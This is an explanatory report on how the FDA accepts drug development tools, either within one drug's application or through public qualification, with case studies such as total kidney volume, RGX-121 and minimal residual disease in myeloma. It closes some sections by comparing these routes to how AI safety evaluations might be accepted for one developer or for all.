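# Product-specific acceptance and public qualification of drug development tools, and what they suggest for AI evaluations

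## Drug development tools and the two ways a regulator can accept them

A drug development tool is a method, material or measure used to develop and evaluate drugs, such as a blood test that reveals early kidney damage or a questionnaire about pain. A company that wants to use such a tool to support an important claim, for instance that its drug works, needs the regulator to agree that the tool is good enough for that purpose. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can do this in two ways. It can accept the tool within the development and approval of one drug, in which case the next company has to make its own case. Or it can qualify the tool, which is a formal public decision that any company can rely on. Developers of advanced AI models also run tests and cite the results when they argue that a model is safe enough to release, so there is a similar choice between accepting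 a test for one developer and accepting it for all.

### Biomarkers, clinical outcomes and endpoints

Much of the vocabulary comes from the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the FDA and the National Institutes of Health. A biomarker is a measured characteristic that indicates a normal biological process, a disease or a response to treatment. Examples include blood pressure, molecules in the blood and the size of an organ on a scan. Patients need not notice any of these, and the definition excludes measures of how a person feels, functions or survives.

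Clinical outcome assessments measure how a patient feels or functions. Examples include rating pain on a numbered scale and a timed 25-foot walk.

An endpoint is the outcome a trial measures to decide whether a drug works. Its definition has to state exactly what is assessed, when, and with what instrument. For example, a trial could use the change in fasting blood sugar between the first day of treatment and week 24, but "blood sugar" alone would be too vague.

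A surrogate endpoint is a biomarker that takes the place of a direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive. For example, strokes are rare enough that a trial counting them needs many patients and a long time. Many trials of different drugs have shown that lowering blood pressure lowers the risk of stroke, so a new trial can measure blood pressure instead. By the FDA's count, surrogate endpoints were the basis for 45 percent of its new drug approvals from 2010 to 2012.

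A biomarker can predict death without showing whether a drug will prevent it. *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), by the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, gives the example of irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, patients with more than ten premature beats an hour have a much higher risk of sudden death, so investigators tried three drugs that suppress these beats. The drugs suppressed them very well but markedly increased deaths. To establish a biomarker as a surrogate for an outcome, someone has to show that a drug's effect on the biomarker predicts its effect on the outcome.

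US regulators therefore grade surrogates by the strength of the evidence. A validated surrogate can support ordinary approval, which the FDA calls traditional. One that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit can support accelerated approval, a faster route for drugs that treat serious diseases. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

### How a drug reaches approval

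A drug's sponsor is the company or other body that develops it and applies for its approval. According to the FDA, the sponsor must file an investigational new drug application (IND) before it can give the drug to people. The IND contains the sponsor's results from animals and its plans for human trials. Human testing can begin if the FDA judges it reasonably safe and a local ethics board approves the trial plans.

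Phase 1 trials usually test the drug in 20 to 80 healthy volunteers, mainly to find side effects. Phase 2 trials test it in up to about 300 patients for early signs that it works. Phase 3 trials usually enroll several hundred to about 3,000 people and provide most of the evidence of benefit. The sponsor and the FDA try to agree on the phase 3 design before the trials start. The most important design choice is the endpoint, because if the FDA later rejects it, the sponsor may have spent years measuring the wrong outcome.

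The sponsor then files a new drug application (NDA), or a biologics license application (BLA) for products such as vaccines and antibodies. The application contains all the animal and human data and the analyses, and describes how the sponsor makes the drug. The FDA aims to act on at least 90 percent of standard applications within ten months, and its goal for priority drugs is six months.

The FDA's Office of New Drugs handles most of this work. It has 27 review divisions, each responsible for a group of diseases, so different divisions review heart drugs and antidepressants. The division reviewing a drug also decides whether a tool is good enough for that drug.

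### Context of use

Whether a biomarker is good enough depends on what it is used for. The FDA uses the term "context of use" for the exact statement of what a tool is for, in whom, and for which decision. This statement usually gives a category of biomarker followed by a use in drug development. One example in the FDA's *Context of Use* is a safety biomarker for detecting acute drug-induced changes to the kidney's tubules in male rats; using it in female rats would require a different statement.

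In *Common Context of Use Deficiencies to Avoid* (2026), the FDA tells applicants seeking qualification to name a single use in one well-defined patient population and one disease. It also rejects tools meant for patient care or for a company's internal decisions.

The scope is narrow because the evidence needed depends on the harm a wrong answer would do. The FDA's draft guidance *Biomarker Qualification* (2018) sets out this principle. Reviewers can tolerate more uncertainty when the likely benefits of using a biomarker far outweigh the risks, or when something else would catch its mistakes, but they should expect stronger evidence when the benefits only narrowly outweigh the risks.

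Total kidney volume is a good example of such a biomarker. In autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition, cysts slowly enlarge the kidneys, and kidney function deteriorates over decades in up to half of diagnosed patients. Trials are difficult because many enrolled patients will not get noticeably worse before the trial ends, with or without the drug. A consortium asked the FDA to qualify total kidney volume as a way to select patients who probably would get worse in that time.

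Its evidence came from three patient registries and two studies that had followed patients over time, according to the FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Review for Total Kidney Volume*. The FDA's statisticians narrowed the data to 925 people who resembled trial participants, 300 of whom had lost 30 percent of their kidney function. Adding kidney volume to age and current kidney function improved the prediction of who would decline. The gain looked modest when the statisticians tested their model on data they had held back, but the agency's existing clinical trial data also supported it. They estimated that a trial admitting only patients with kidneys larger than one liter would need to screen about 25 people and enroll about 9 to see one such decline over three years. Without that rule, it would need to screen about 13 and enroll about 11.

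These numbers are modest, and the reviewers listed many weaknesses in the data, such as kidney tests at irregular intervals and patients who were not a random sample. They still recommended qualification, but for a narrower use than the consortium had proposed. The consortium also wanted to use kidney volume to predict two more severe outcomes, but too few patients had reached those for a meaningful analysis. The leniency makes sense because kidney volume is used to choose patients for a trial, not to judge whether the drug works. If it predicts badly, the trial recruits some unsuitable patients and is less likely to detect a real effect.

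If a sponsor wants to use the same scan as an endpoint, the claim becomes that a drug that slows kidney growth will preserve kidney function. If that claim is false, patients may take a useless drug for years. Observational data from registries can support the claim but cannot settle it. Validating a surrogate generally takes several randomized trials showing that a drug's effect on the biomarker predicts its effect on the patient. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists total kidney volume as suitable for accelerated approval only, with a note that no approved drug has yet relied on it.

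Bone density shows how much evidence the more demanding use can require. Doctors have measured it routinely since the 1980s and use it to diagnose osteoporosis. According to the Institute for Progress' *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, a group of academics pooled individual records of more than 150,000 participants in 50 randomized trials to show that it could replace fractures as an endpoint. Regulators had reason to be cautious, because in an earlier trial fluoride had raised bone density without reducing fractures, as the new bone was more brittle.

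In December of that effort's twelfth year, the FDA (2025) qualified one measure, the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months on a particular kind of X-ray scan. The decision covers phase 3 trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. It does not cover men. For them, the FDA accepts bone density, according to its table of surrogates, only after the drug has been shown to work against spinal fractures in postmenopausal women.

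### Analytical and clinical validation

A tool can fail because it measures badly or because what it measures does not bear on the decision. Analytical validation checks for the first problem. For a blood pressure cuff, this means testing whether repeated readings agree with one another and with a trusted instrument. Clinical validation checks whether the reading has the meaning that the context of use gives it, for example whether a lower reading goes with fewer strokes. In the heartbeat trials, the investigators could count premature beats accurately, but they were wrong about what a reduction in the count meant for patients.

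The kidney case involved both analytical and clinical work. The analytical work concerned how well kidney volume was measured. About half of the patients had their baseline volume measured by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and the rest by computed tomography or ultrasound. Ultrasound is less accurate and less precise than MRI, so the FDA's statisticians used the MRI figure wherever they had one, while the consortium had averaged the results of different scans. Tracing the kidney's outline also gives a more certain volume than treating the kidney as a regular ellipsoid. The clinical question, whether a large kidney predicts a loss of function, cannot be answered by improving the scanners.

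The two kinds of validation depend on each other. A noisy test can hide a real relationship between a biomarker and an outcome, and researchers need a reliable test before they can choose a sensible cutoff. Even so, the FDA qualifies the biomarker, not the method of measuring it, according to its *About Biomarkers and Qualification*. A company may use a different test from the one used to produce the original evidence, but it should show that its test performs as well.

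### The two routes

Product-specific acceptance takes place within the development of one drug. The sponsor proposes the tool and, if it is new, is responsible for all of its development. The review division then decides whether the tool is adequate for that drug in those patients. The FDA's *Pathways for Biomarker Integration in Drug Development* describes this as the most common route for biomarkers. In an FDA training video, *Transcript Biomarker Terminology*, Shashi Amur of the FDA explains that a biomarker accepted this way needs further review before another drug program can use it. Through acceptance by precedent, a tool can still come to be generally relied on without a qualification decision, as a result of repeated use, official guidance or expert consensus.

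In qualification, the FDA reviews a tool independently of any particular drug. After a formal process, it decides that any developer may rely on the tool within the stated context of use, and it publishes the decision. The person or body that applies is called the requestor and is often a consortium. The FDA's drug center has run a qualification program for biomarkers since 2007, and Congress wrote qualification into law with the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Qualification is meant to spare developers repeated work. An FDA official quoted in AgencyIQ's *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform* described the aim as public adoption, so that someone who wants to monitor kidney safety in a trial doesn't have to evaluate the biomarker from scratch.

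The FDA is not necessarily being inconsistent when it accepts a tool from one sponsor and declines it from another. Duke-Margolis' *Preliminary Policy Roadmap Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* (2026), from Duke University's health policy institute, relays a caution from people on the regulatory side that such differences may come from the disease, the drug's mechanism, the evidence submitted or the risk in the decision. Public qualification is limited in the same way, because the decision applies only within the tool's context of use.

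### The same question for AI

An AI evaluation is a test or study of what an AI model can do or tends to do, used as evidence about risk. For example, one might examine whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough in a given setting. A developer's published risk report can serve as one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

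A safety case, like a drug application, concerns one developer's product, and its evaluations play a role similar to that of biomarkers and endpoints. An evaluation may be harder to reuse for another model than a blood test is to reuse for another drug. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that a model's behavior varies with the prompt, and that its risks change with further training and with the setting in which people use it. Those who read a safety case can accept an evaluation for that model alone. It is unclear whether anyone will ever vouch for a test that all developers can use for a stated purpose, as the FDA does when it qualifies a biomarker.

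## Acceptance inside one drug's application, and how precedent spreads it

A sponsor that wants to use a new biomarker in its own trials includes it in the drug's trial plans, explains why it trusts the biomarker, and asks the review division to comment. It does not file a separate application for the biomarker. The sponsor learns whether the division relied on the biomarker only when the division decides on the drug, which can be several years after its first comments.

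### From the first meeting to the decision

Discussion usually begins at a pre-IND meeting, before the sponsor files its application to begin human trials. At that point the sponsor may have only animal results and some data on untreated patients. It proposes a context of use for the tool, such as choosing a dose or serving as the main endpoint, and asks what evidence that use would need.

The end-of-phase-2 meeting matters most for an endpoint, because by then the sponsor has human data on whether its drug changes the biomarker but has not yet begun its phase 3 trials.

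Sponsors can raise questions that come up at other times in a Type C meeting, the FDA's general category for meetings that are neither urgent nor tied to a milestone. They can also use one to ask about a surrogate endpoint that has never been the main basis for an approval, but they must then bring early human data showing that their drug affects the biomarker at a tolerable dose.

Sponsors complain that this advice often comes too late or is too general to act on. According to the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, the problem is worst when sponsors have to choose a laboratory test, an endpoint and a trial design before the evidence for the biomarker is mature. If they later switch to an improved version of the test, its results may not be comparable with those from the first patients.

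The FDA can agree at a meeting that a trial is worth running and still find the results unconvincing. A sponsor that wants more certainty can ask for a special protocol assessment, a written agreement on the trial's design and planned analysis. But the FDA can depart from that agreement if a substantial scientific issue about the drug's safety or effectiveness emerges after the trial begins.

The sponsor usually gathers its evidence about the biomarker in the same trials that test the drug. This saves time, but one small trial may then have to show both that the drug changes the biomarker and that the change helps patients. If the trial is too short for anyone to get noticeably better or worse, it can show only that the drug changes the biomarker. The sponsor then needs other evidence that the change helps patients, such as records of how the disease progresses without treatment.

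Finally, the sponsor files for approval, and the division's physicians, statisticians and other specialists review the data. They may consult other parts of the FDA or an advisory committee of outside experts. An approval does not always mean that the division relied on the biomarker. If the trial also measured survival, for example, the reviewers may have based their decision on that.

### EGFR status in lung cancer

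FDA's *Pathways for Using Biomarkers in Drug Development* gives EGFR status in lung cancer as its example of a biomarker accepted this way. EGFR, the epidermal growth factor receptor, is a protein on the surface of cells that triggers their growth. In some lung cancers, a mutation keeps the receptor active, and drugs that block it can shrink the tumor. A test for such mutations therefore helps doctors pick the patients likely to benefit.

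This makes EGFR status a predictive biomarker, which indicates who will respond to a particular treatment. Total kidney volume is a prognostic biomarker, which indicates how a patient's disease is likely to progress, whatever the treatment. Researchers can study a prognostic biomarker without any drug, as the kidney consortium did with its patient registries, but to find out whether EGFR status predicts a response, they have to give patients the drug. The companies developing EGFR drugs had to run trials anyway, so it made sense for them to develop the biomarker and the drug together.

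Several companies have since developed EGFR drugs for lung cancer, and they too select patients by mutation. A later company does not have to establish again that these mutations drive some lung tumors, but it must show that its own drug works in the patients it selects and that its test finds them reliably. The FDA explains that other companies can use the information from one drug program if the biomarker turns out to apply more generally.

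### What the decision settles

When the FDA approves a drug, it decides that the evidence for that drug is good enough for a specific use in specific patients. A later drug that relies on the same biomarker needs its own review of that biomarker, even if the same FDA division reviews both drugs. Under accelerated approval, the biomarker remains in question even for the first drug until further trials confirm the drug's benefit.

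The public can read the drug's label, which states who should receive the drug and summarizes the main trials. For new drugs, the FDA also publishes its reviewers' assessments, after removing trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The assessments can show in some detail why the reviewers trusted a biomarker and what worried them.

The individual patient records, the full details of the laboratory test and the minutes of the sponsor's meetings with the FDA usually stay in the sponsor's file. A second sponsor can therefore cite the first approval and use the published reasoning, but it cannot reanalyze the data to see whether a cutoff would hold in its own patients. Industry representatives told the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy that patients' consent forms, privacy rules and legal agreements can prevent even a willing sponsor from sharing its data.

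A second sponsor also can't easily tell how much the first approval will help its own case. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy recommends that the FDA explain how it weighs earlier acceptance when a company proposes the biomarker for a new disease, population or test. It also recommends that the agency make clear in a refusal whether it doubts the biomarker itself or finds the drug's effect on it too small. Other companies need to know which, because a biomarker that failed with a weak drug may be usable with a stronger one.

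### The refusal of RGX-121

Hunter syndrome is a rare inherited disease, almost always affecting boys, in which the body lacks an enzyme that breaks down certain large sugar molecules. One of these, heparan sulfate, builds up in the brain and other organs. In the severe form, children's mental development stalls and then declines, while the milder form has little effect on it. Regenxbio's gene therapy RGX-121 aims to supply the brain with a working gene for the enzyme through a single injection into the surrounding fluid.

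Regenxbio's main trial had 13 children aged 4 to 56 months and no untreated group. It would have taken years to see whether the children's minds developed better than expected, so the company proposed a surrogate endpoint: the level of D2S6, a component of heparan sulfate, in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. A child counted as a responder if the level was below 100 nanograms per milliliter 16 weeks after treatment. Regenxbio took this cutoff from the highest level it had found in patients with the milder form of the disease.

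The FDA (2026) refused approval on February 7. In its letter, the agency acknowledged that it had "agreed in principle to the study protocol", but said it had raised concerns about the surrogate and its threshold throughout the program, starting with the pre-IND meeting. It had told Regenxbio that the company could pursue accelerated approval but that these concerns might become issues in the review. The published letter is partly redacted as confidential where it refers to these meetings, so outsiders cannot fully trace who said what and when.

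The evidence for the threshold was thin. Regenxbio had derived it from the spinal fluid of 51 patients, only seven of whom were Hunter patients from outside its own trial. Four of those seven had the milder form, so the line between mild and severe disease depended on four people. Five children in Regenxbio's studies had at least one reading below 100 before treatment, and two of them already had profound cognitive impairment. If a severely affected child can have a reading below 100 without treatment, such a reading after treatment is weak evidence that the therapy has worked.

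The reviewers could not establish that lower levels led to better mental development either. According to Regenxbio's own study of untreated patients, children with the severe form can keep gaining skills until they are about five and a half or six. The company had followed most of the children in the trial for only 52 weeks, and they were still too young to show whether they would avoid the later decline. Staff had also drawn the fluid from different places before treatment, including the lower back and the brain's ventricles, but only from the lower back afterwards, which may have made each child's readings vary more. The FDA doubted that all 13 children had the severe form and that the untreated patients Regenxbio used for comparison were similar enough.

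Joseph Muenzer, a Hunter syndrome specialist who consults for Regenxbio and its competitor Denali Therapeutics, rejected the criticism of the biomarker. He explained in Fierce Biotech's *FDA details rationale for rejecting rare disease gene therapy from Regenxbio* that laboratories calculate heparan sulfate by adding up its components, including D2S6. A group of experts had also published a consensus in 2024 that heparan sulfate was suitable to support accelerated approval in Hunter syndrome and related diseases. This reasonably answers the FDA's complaint that D2S6 was unfamiliar, but it doesn't address the problem that the threshold was based on four patients.

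In March 2026 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Denali's drug for Hunter syndrome, Avlayah, on the basis of a reduction in heparan sulfate in the same fluid. Denali had better evidence, which helps explain why the two decisions differed. Its trial enrolled 47 children, and heparan sulfate fell by an average of 91 percent in the 44 whose levels were measured at week 24. None of the children started within the normal range, but 93 percent of those measured were within it by then. Denali could therefore compare its patients with a normal level instead of having to draw a line between two forms of the disease. It was also running a randomized trial to test whether patients benefit, which was more than 95 percent enrolled.

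The two drugs also went to different parts of the FDA, Avlayah to the drug center and RGX-121 to the biologics center. The head of the biologics center, Vinay Prasad, had a reputation for preferring randomized trials that measure clinical outcomes, according to Fierce Biotech. Muenzer suspected that Prasad was using the objections as a pretext to turn down accelerated approvals. A government spokesman replied that career scientists had made the decision. The difference in evidence could explain the two outcomes by itself, but the drug center might still have been more lenient with RGX-121.

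Regenxbio appealed. In June, Regenxbio (2026) announced that the FDA now considered its existing data sufficient for an accelerated approval review. The agency would look at the longer-term results the company already had, and would not require new patients or an untreated control group. Regenxbio's chief executive mentioned encouraging signals from new FDA leadership. Gardner (2026), in *Regenxbio to resubmit gene therapy as FDA backtracks on another drug rejection*, described a backlog of rejections under the previous commissioner, Marty Makary, that appeared to contradict earlier agreements with drugmakers.

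Two months later the FDA halted the program because scans had found small nodules or cysts in the spines of five participants. The findings had caused no symptoms and radiologists thought they were probably benign, but Regenxbio (2026) no longer expected to resubmit its application soon. The FDA has therefore not settled whether it would accept Regenxbio's version of the biomarker. Because that question is part of one drug's application, a safety problem unrelated to the biomarker can leave it unanswered.

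### The rare disease pilot

The Rare Disease Endpoint Advancement pilot gives more help at an earlier stage to some sponsors who are developing a new endpoint to show that a treatment for a rare disease works. The FDA set it up under its 2022 agreement with the drug industry on user fees, which fund much of the agency's review work. The FDA accepts at most three proposals a year and offers each up to four additional meetings about the endpoint.

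A sponsor normally needs an active IND or a pre-IND program to take part in the pilot, although the FDA also considers sponsors studying the course of a disease in untreated patients. The endpoint is still part of that sponsor's program, and admission to the pilot does not mean that the FDA accepts the endpoint. Others can learn more from the pilot than from ordinary meetings because participants agree that the FDA may present parts of their work as a case study, even before it approves the drug.

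Companies and researchers without a drug program can ask the FDA for a Critical Path Innovation Meeting to discuss a new method in general terms. These discussions are independent of any product and do not bind either side.

### Scientific advice in Europe

In the European Union, a company can ask the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for scientific advice on its development plan. The company sends specific questions and its own position on each. A working party of specialists recommends a reply, and the agency's committee on human medicines adopts it. The advice is not legally binding. As in the United States, a company applying to market a drug makes no separate submission for the biomarker.

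The letters are confidential, but Huber, Zinserling and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Insights on Biomarker‐Based Patient Selection*, reviewed those from 2018 to 2020 for discussions of biomarkers that companies used to select patients. Of the 212 procedures their search found, only 45 discussed these biomarkers in any depth, and another 107 mentioned biomarkers only in general terms. This is partly because the committee responds to the questions it receives, so a company that describes a biomarker without asking about it may get no opinion on it.

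In almost half of the 45 procedures, the company and the committee disagreed about the biomarker's role. Most often the company believed it was predictive or prognostic and the committee thought this was unclear. Eleven procedures dealt with choosing a cutoff. In one, the company wanted to reuse a cutoff from an early trial of a single drug in a trial of a combination, and the committee asked it to justify this. The committee also repeatedly told companies to choose a cutoff with one set of data and test it with another, preferably from a separate study. Regenxbio had not done this for its threshold.

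Huber and colleagues could not name the companies, the biomarkers or the proposed uses of the drugs. Their review shows other companies which mistakes are common, but not which biomarkers the committee found convincing.

The committee asked for less evidence when a biomarker was familiar. For certain cancers, some companies supported their use of PD-L1, a protein that helps tumors evade the immune system, with only general references to the literature. The committee accepted this because PD-L1 was already well established as a prognostic biomarker in those cancers. For novel biomarkers, it wanted data and a biological rationale.

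### Acceptance by precedent

The companies using PD-L1 benefited from acceptance by precedent, in which general reliance on a tool builds up without a qualification decision. Enough evidence and experience had accumulated that the committee no longer needed each company to start from the beginning.

Precedent often begins with product-specific acceptance. One sponsor persuades an FDA division to rely on a biomarker, other sponsors do the same, and reviewers become familiar with its strengths and weaknesses. The FDA may then mention the biomarker in guidance or in approved labels if it seems useful for other drugs. EGFR status spread this way. A sponsor can usually name the approvals that support its case, but it has to judge how far they apply to its own drug, because no one has published a context of use that covers them all.

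Qualification gives developers such a statement. It also makes someone responsible for assembling the evidence for a particular use and taking it through the FDA's three-stage review. With precedent, the evidence comes from researchers and companies pursuing their own aims. Marc Walton of the FDA pointed out in a presentation on biomarkers that this evidence usually takes a very long time to accumulate because nobody directs its collection. The studies can also be hard to compare, since they may have used different tests, patients and definitions.

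A well-established precedent can be as useful as a qualification. A company with a new drug for high blood pressure doesn't have to prove again that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. A recent precedent is less useful. Another company working on Hunter syndrome can now cite Avlayah, but if it measures heparan sulfate differently or treats older patients, it will have to explain why the precedent still applies.

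### Minimal residual disease in multiple myeloma

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, a type of immune cell in the bone marrow. Trials of myeloma drugs have often measured the overall response rate, the share of patients whose cancer shrinks by a set amount. Treatments have improved so much that this rate no longer shows which drugs are better. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of MRD and Complete Response*, response rates now commonly exceed 60 to 70 percent in patients whose disease has returned or resisted treatment, and are about 90 percent in newly diagnosed patients. Sponsors can instead measure how long patients live without their cancer getting worse, known as progression-free survival, but this takes longer as treatments improve.

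Minimal residual disease is cancer that remains in the marrow at levels too low for routine tests to detect. Under 2016 criteria from an international group of myeloma specialists, a patient is negative if they meet the definition of a complete response and sensitive tests find no more than one tumor cell in 100,000. A trial can measure this within about a year.

Patients with milder disease might be more likely both to become negative and to live longer, whichever drug they took. So, as with premature heartbeats, it is not enough that patients with better readings live longer. A drug that makes more patients negative than its comparator does should also delay the cancer's return longer.

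According to *Iberdomide enters multiple myeloma care*, the EVIDENCE meta-analysis pooled individual patient data from randomized trials and found a close link between testing negative for residual disease and later outcomes. Across trials, larger effects on residual disease also went together with larger effects on progression-free survival.

A separate meta-analysis suggests that this link between a drug's two effects is much less certain in some patients. Ntanasis‐Stathopoulos, Filippatos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Minimal Residual Disease Negativity as a Surrogate Endpoint for Treatment Efficacy*, combined randomized trials with 15,304 patients and calculated how closely each treatment's effect on the odds of becoming negative for residual disease tracked its effect on survival. Overall, better results on residual disease went with longer progression-free survival (a slope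 of -0.20, where more negative means a stronger relationship) and longer overall survival (-0.12). The slope for progression-free survival was -0.35 in newly diagnosed patients but only -0.06 in those whose disease had returned or resisted treatment. The second figure was not statistically significant, so these trials do not establish whether the relationship holds in that group.

In April 2024 an FDA advisory committee voted unanimously that minimal residual disease was reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. The supporting analyses used a threshold of one cell in 100,000, measured by 12 months, according to *From Spatial Heterogeneity to Real-Time Monitoring*. "Reasonably likely" is enough only for accelerated approval, but people can easily omit this limit when they repeat the precedent. In *MRD in multiple myeloma*, Caravita di Toritto and Rago (2026) write that the vote reinforced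 the measure's role as a "validated surrogate", which by the FDA's definition would be enough for traditional approval.

The FDA followed the vote in January 2026 with draft guidance, *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma*, which covers the use of both measures to support accelerated approval. A sponsor can seek accelerated approval using early results on residual disease, then keep following the same patients to see whether they live longer or go longer without progression. If they do, the same trial can also support traditional approval.

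Several parts of the FDA issued the guidance together, including its drug, biologics and device centers. So a company with a cell therapy and a company with a pill can start from the same advice, even though different centers review their products. The two Hunter syndrome companies had no shared document like this to cite in their dispute.

The guidance is still a draft, and its recommendations are not binding. The FDA asks sponsors to discuss their trials with the review division because trial designs and tests for residual disease are still changing (CancerNetwork, *FDA Issues Guidance on MRD, CR Outcomes for Multiple Myeloma Approvals*). Some commenters wanted more examples of appropriate use and asked the FDA to extend the guidance to other blood cancers (Craven, 2026, *Commenters seek clarity, expansion of multiple myeloma accelerated approval draft guidance*). The evidence for myeloma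 may not apply to those cancers, which respond to different drugs and return at different rates.

The FDA has since approved iberdomide, a myeloma drug, on the basis of minimal residual disease. The supporting trial, EXCALIBER-RRMM, enrolled patients whose disease had returned or resisted earlier treatment. In this group, Ntanasis‐Stathopoulos and colleagues found no significant relationship between effects on residual disease and effects on progression-free survival. The trial will later report progression-free and overall survival, so it will test the surrogate as well as the drug. According to *Iberdomide enters multiple myeloma care*, the early results show that the treatment clears the disease more deeply, but not whether patients live longer or better.

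### The table of surrogate endpoints

A company can look for precedents in the FDA's public table of surrogate endpoints. The 2016 law that established qualification also requires the agency to publish this table. Each row lists a disease, a patient group, a surrogate endpoint, the kind of drug it applies to, and whether it is suitable for accelerated or traditional approval. Most of these endpoints have already supported an approval. Others, such as total kidney volume, are ones the FDA thinks sponsors could use.

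The table saves a sponsor from searching through years of review documents and gives it a good reason to raise an endpoint with the division. The FDA still decides case by case whether the sponsor can use that endpoint, considering the disease, the patients, how the drug works and the treatments already available. The table's rows also leave out much of what a sponsor needs to design a trial, such as how large a change would be convincing and which data persuaded the reviewers.

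How a drug works can matter even when the disease and the patients are the same, as it did with fluoride and bone density. A sponsor whose drug acts on bone in a new way could cite the table's entry for bone density at its pre-IND meeting, and the division could still ask for evidence that the denser bone is stronger.

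## Qualification of a tool for every developer

A research group with a promising biomarker may have no drug of its own, and so no drug application in which to propose the biomarker. Qualification lets the group submit the biomarker directly to the FDA. Congress set out the procedure in 2016, when it added section 507 to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section appears in the U.S. Code as *Qualification of drug development tools*.

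### What the law provides

Almost anyone can be a requestor. The law mentions drug sponsors and research consortia, and the FDA also welcomes universities and patient groups. The requestor proposes a tool and a context of use, and the FDA must assess the scientific merit of the evidence.

Once the FDA has qualified a tool, "any person" may use it within its context of use to support the approval of a drug, including accelerated approval, or trials of an experimental one. A company that had no part in the original work has the same right as the requestor. The company must still prove that its own drug works, because section 507 leaves the standard of evidence for drugs unchanged. For example, a sponsor can use total kidney volume to choose patients without arguing again that large kidneys predict decline, but it must show that its drug helps those patients.

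Seeking qualification is voluntary. According to the FDA's *Qualification Process for Drug Development Tools* (2020), a sponsor can still use an unqualified tool, or use a qualified one for a different purpose, if the review division agrees. That agreement does not make the tool qualified. The agency explains in *Qualifying a Biomarker through the Biomarker Qualification Program* that earlier use of a biomarker to support claims on a drug's label does not make it qualified either.

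The law also requires the FDA to publish far more about a qualification submission than about an ordinary drug application. For each one, the agency has to post the stage the submission has reached, the requestor's documents, including any data in them, and its own written decision. When it qualifies a tool, it also publishes its reviews. It posts refusals too and keeps information about withdrawn projects on its website, so other researchers can learn why a biomarker fell short. This much disclosure can also discourage companies from applying.

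These rules have exceptions. The FDA doesn't have to reveal trade secrets or confidential commercial information from drug applications. Since 2019 it has also been able to withhold information that could affect national security, if the tool might help develop drugs against threats such as pandemics.

The FDA can modify or rescind a qualification if the tool turns out to be unsuitable for its context of use, for instance because of new data. It must publish the change, and the requestor can ask for a meeting before the change takes effect. If a company is already relying on the tool in a trial or an application, the FDA would notify the company, which should then work out with its review division what to do. Someone other than the original requestor can also submit evidence for a revised tool or a different use, and the FDA may add a new qualification alongside the old one or merge the two.

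The FDA qualifies a biomarker, not the test that measures it, so qualification does not give one test maker exclusive rights. But the agency won't qualify a biomarker that nobody can measure reliably, and it examines the requestor's test closely, particularly early in the process. A sponsor that prefers another test still has to justify that test to its review division.

### The three stages

The requestor begins by submitting a short letter of intent that describes the tool, the drug development problem it would help solve, and the proposed context of use. The FDA considers whether the tool would be useful and whether the project looks feasible, and aims to finish its review within three months. Requestors can ask for a meeting before submitting the letter and bring a draft.

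If the FDA accepts the letter, the requestor submits a qualification plan that covers the existing evidence, the gaps in it, and the studies that would fill them. The plan should also explain in detail how the requestor measures the biomarker and how well the test performs. The FDA aims to review the plan within six months, and its reply lists the data it will want at the end of the process. Before paying for a large study, a consortium can therefore find out whether the agency thinks the study would answer the right question.

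The full qualification package contains the results. The FDA expects it to include complete study reports, the statistical code for the main analyses and, unless the agency has agreed that summaries are enough, data on individual patients. The FDA aims to finish its review in ten months. It can qualify the tool, decline to, or qualify it for a context of use other than the one proposed, as its reviewers recommended for total kidney volume.

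At every stage, FDA staff first check that the submission is complete and understandable. If it is, they issue a memorandum, and the review period begins only then. Experts from the agency, and sometimes from outside, review the science and make a recommendation. A committee of scientists and senior medical officers from the drug and biologics centers then decides.

The three targets add up to 19 months, but a project can take much longer. The FDA sets no time limit for its initial check, and the requestor may need years between stages to run its studies. The agency may also move faster or slower depending on a project's priority, which reflects, for example, how severe the disease is and whether patients have other treatments.

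The last stage alone took more than 23 months for glutamate dehydrogenase, a biomarker for monitoring liver safety. According to the FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025), the agency received the full package from the Critical Path Institute, a nonprofit, on December 2, 2023, and qualified the biomarker on November 12, 2025. Some of this time may not count against the ten-month target, because the ten months don't start on the day a package arrives.

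A requestor whose submission is refused at any stage can revise it and try again, or start over with a new letter of intent.

Requestors often lack the data to support the use they ultimately want. In its 2018 draft guidance, the FDA suggested that they could start with a more limited use. A consortium might first qualify a biomarker that shows how the body responds to a drug, for choosing a dose. More trials would then include the biomarker, and their results might eventually support its use as an endpoint.

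### Letters of support, device clearance and drug approval

In a letter of support, the FDA briefly describes the potential value of a biomarker and encourages further study of it. Such a letter may help a consortium attract partners and data, but unlike a qualification, it does not entitle anyone to rely on the biomarker in a drug application.

Clearance of a diagnostic device allows a company to market a test to doctors for use in patient care. A cleared test may measure a protein accurately without anyone having shown that the protein is useful for a particular decision in drug development. Qualification does not mean that the FDA has reviewed the test for use in patients, so a company that wants to sell the test to hospitals has to apply separately.

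Approval of a drug, unlike qualification, gives other companies no right to rely on the biomarkers that supported it.

### ISTAND and unusual tools

The FDA has separate qualification programs for biomarkers, clinical outcome assessments and animal models. The animal model program is for drugs, such as anthrax treatments, that the agency can approve on the basis of animal studies because testing their effectiveness in people would be unethical.

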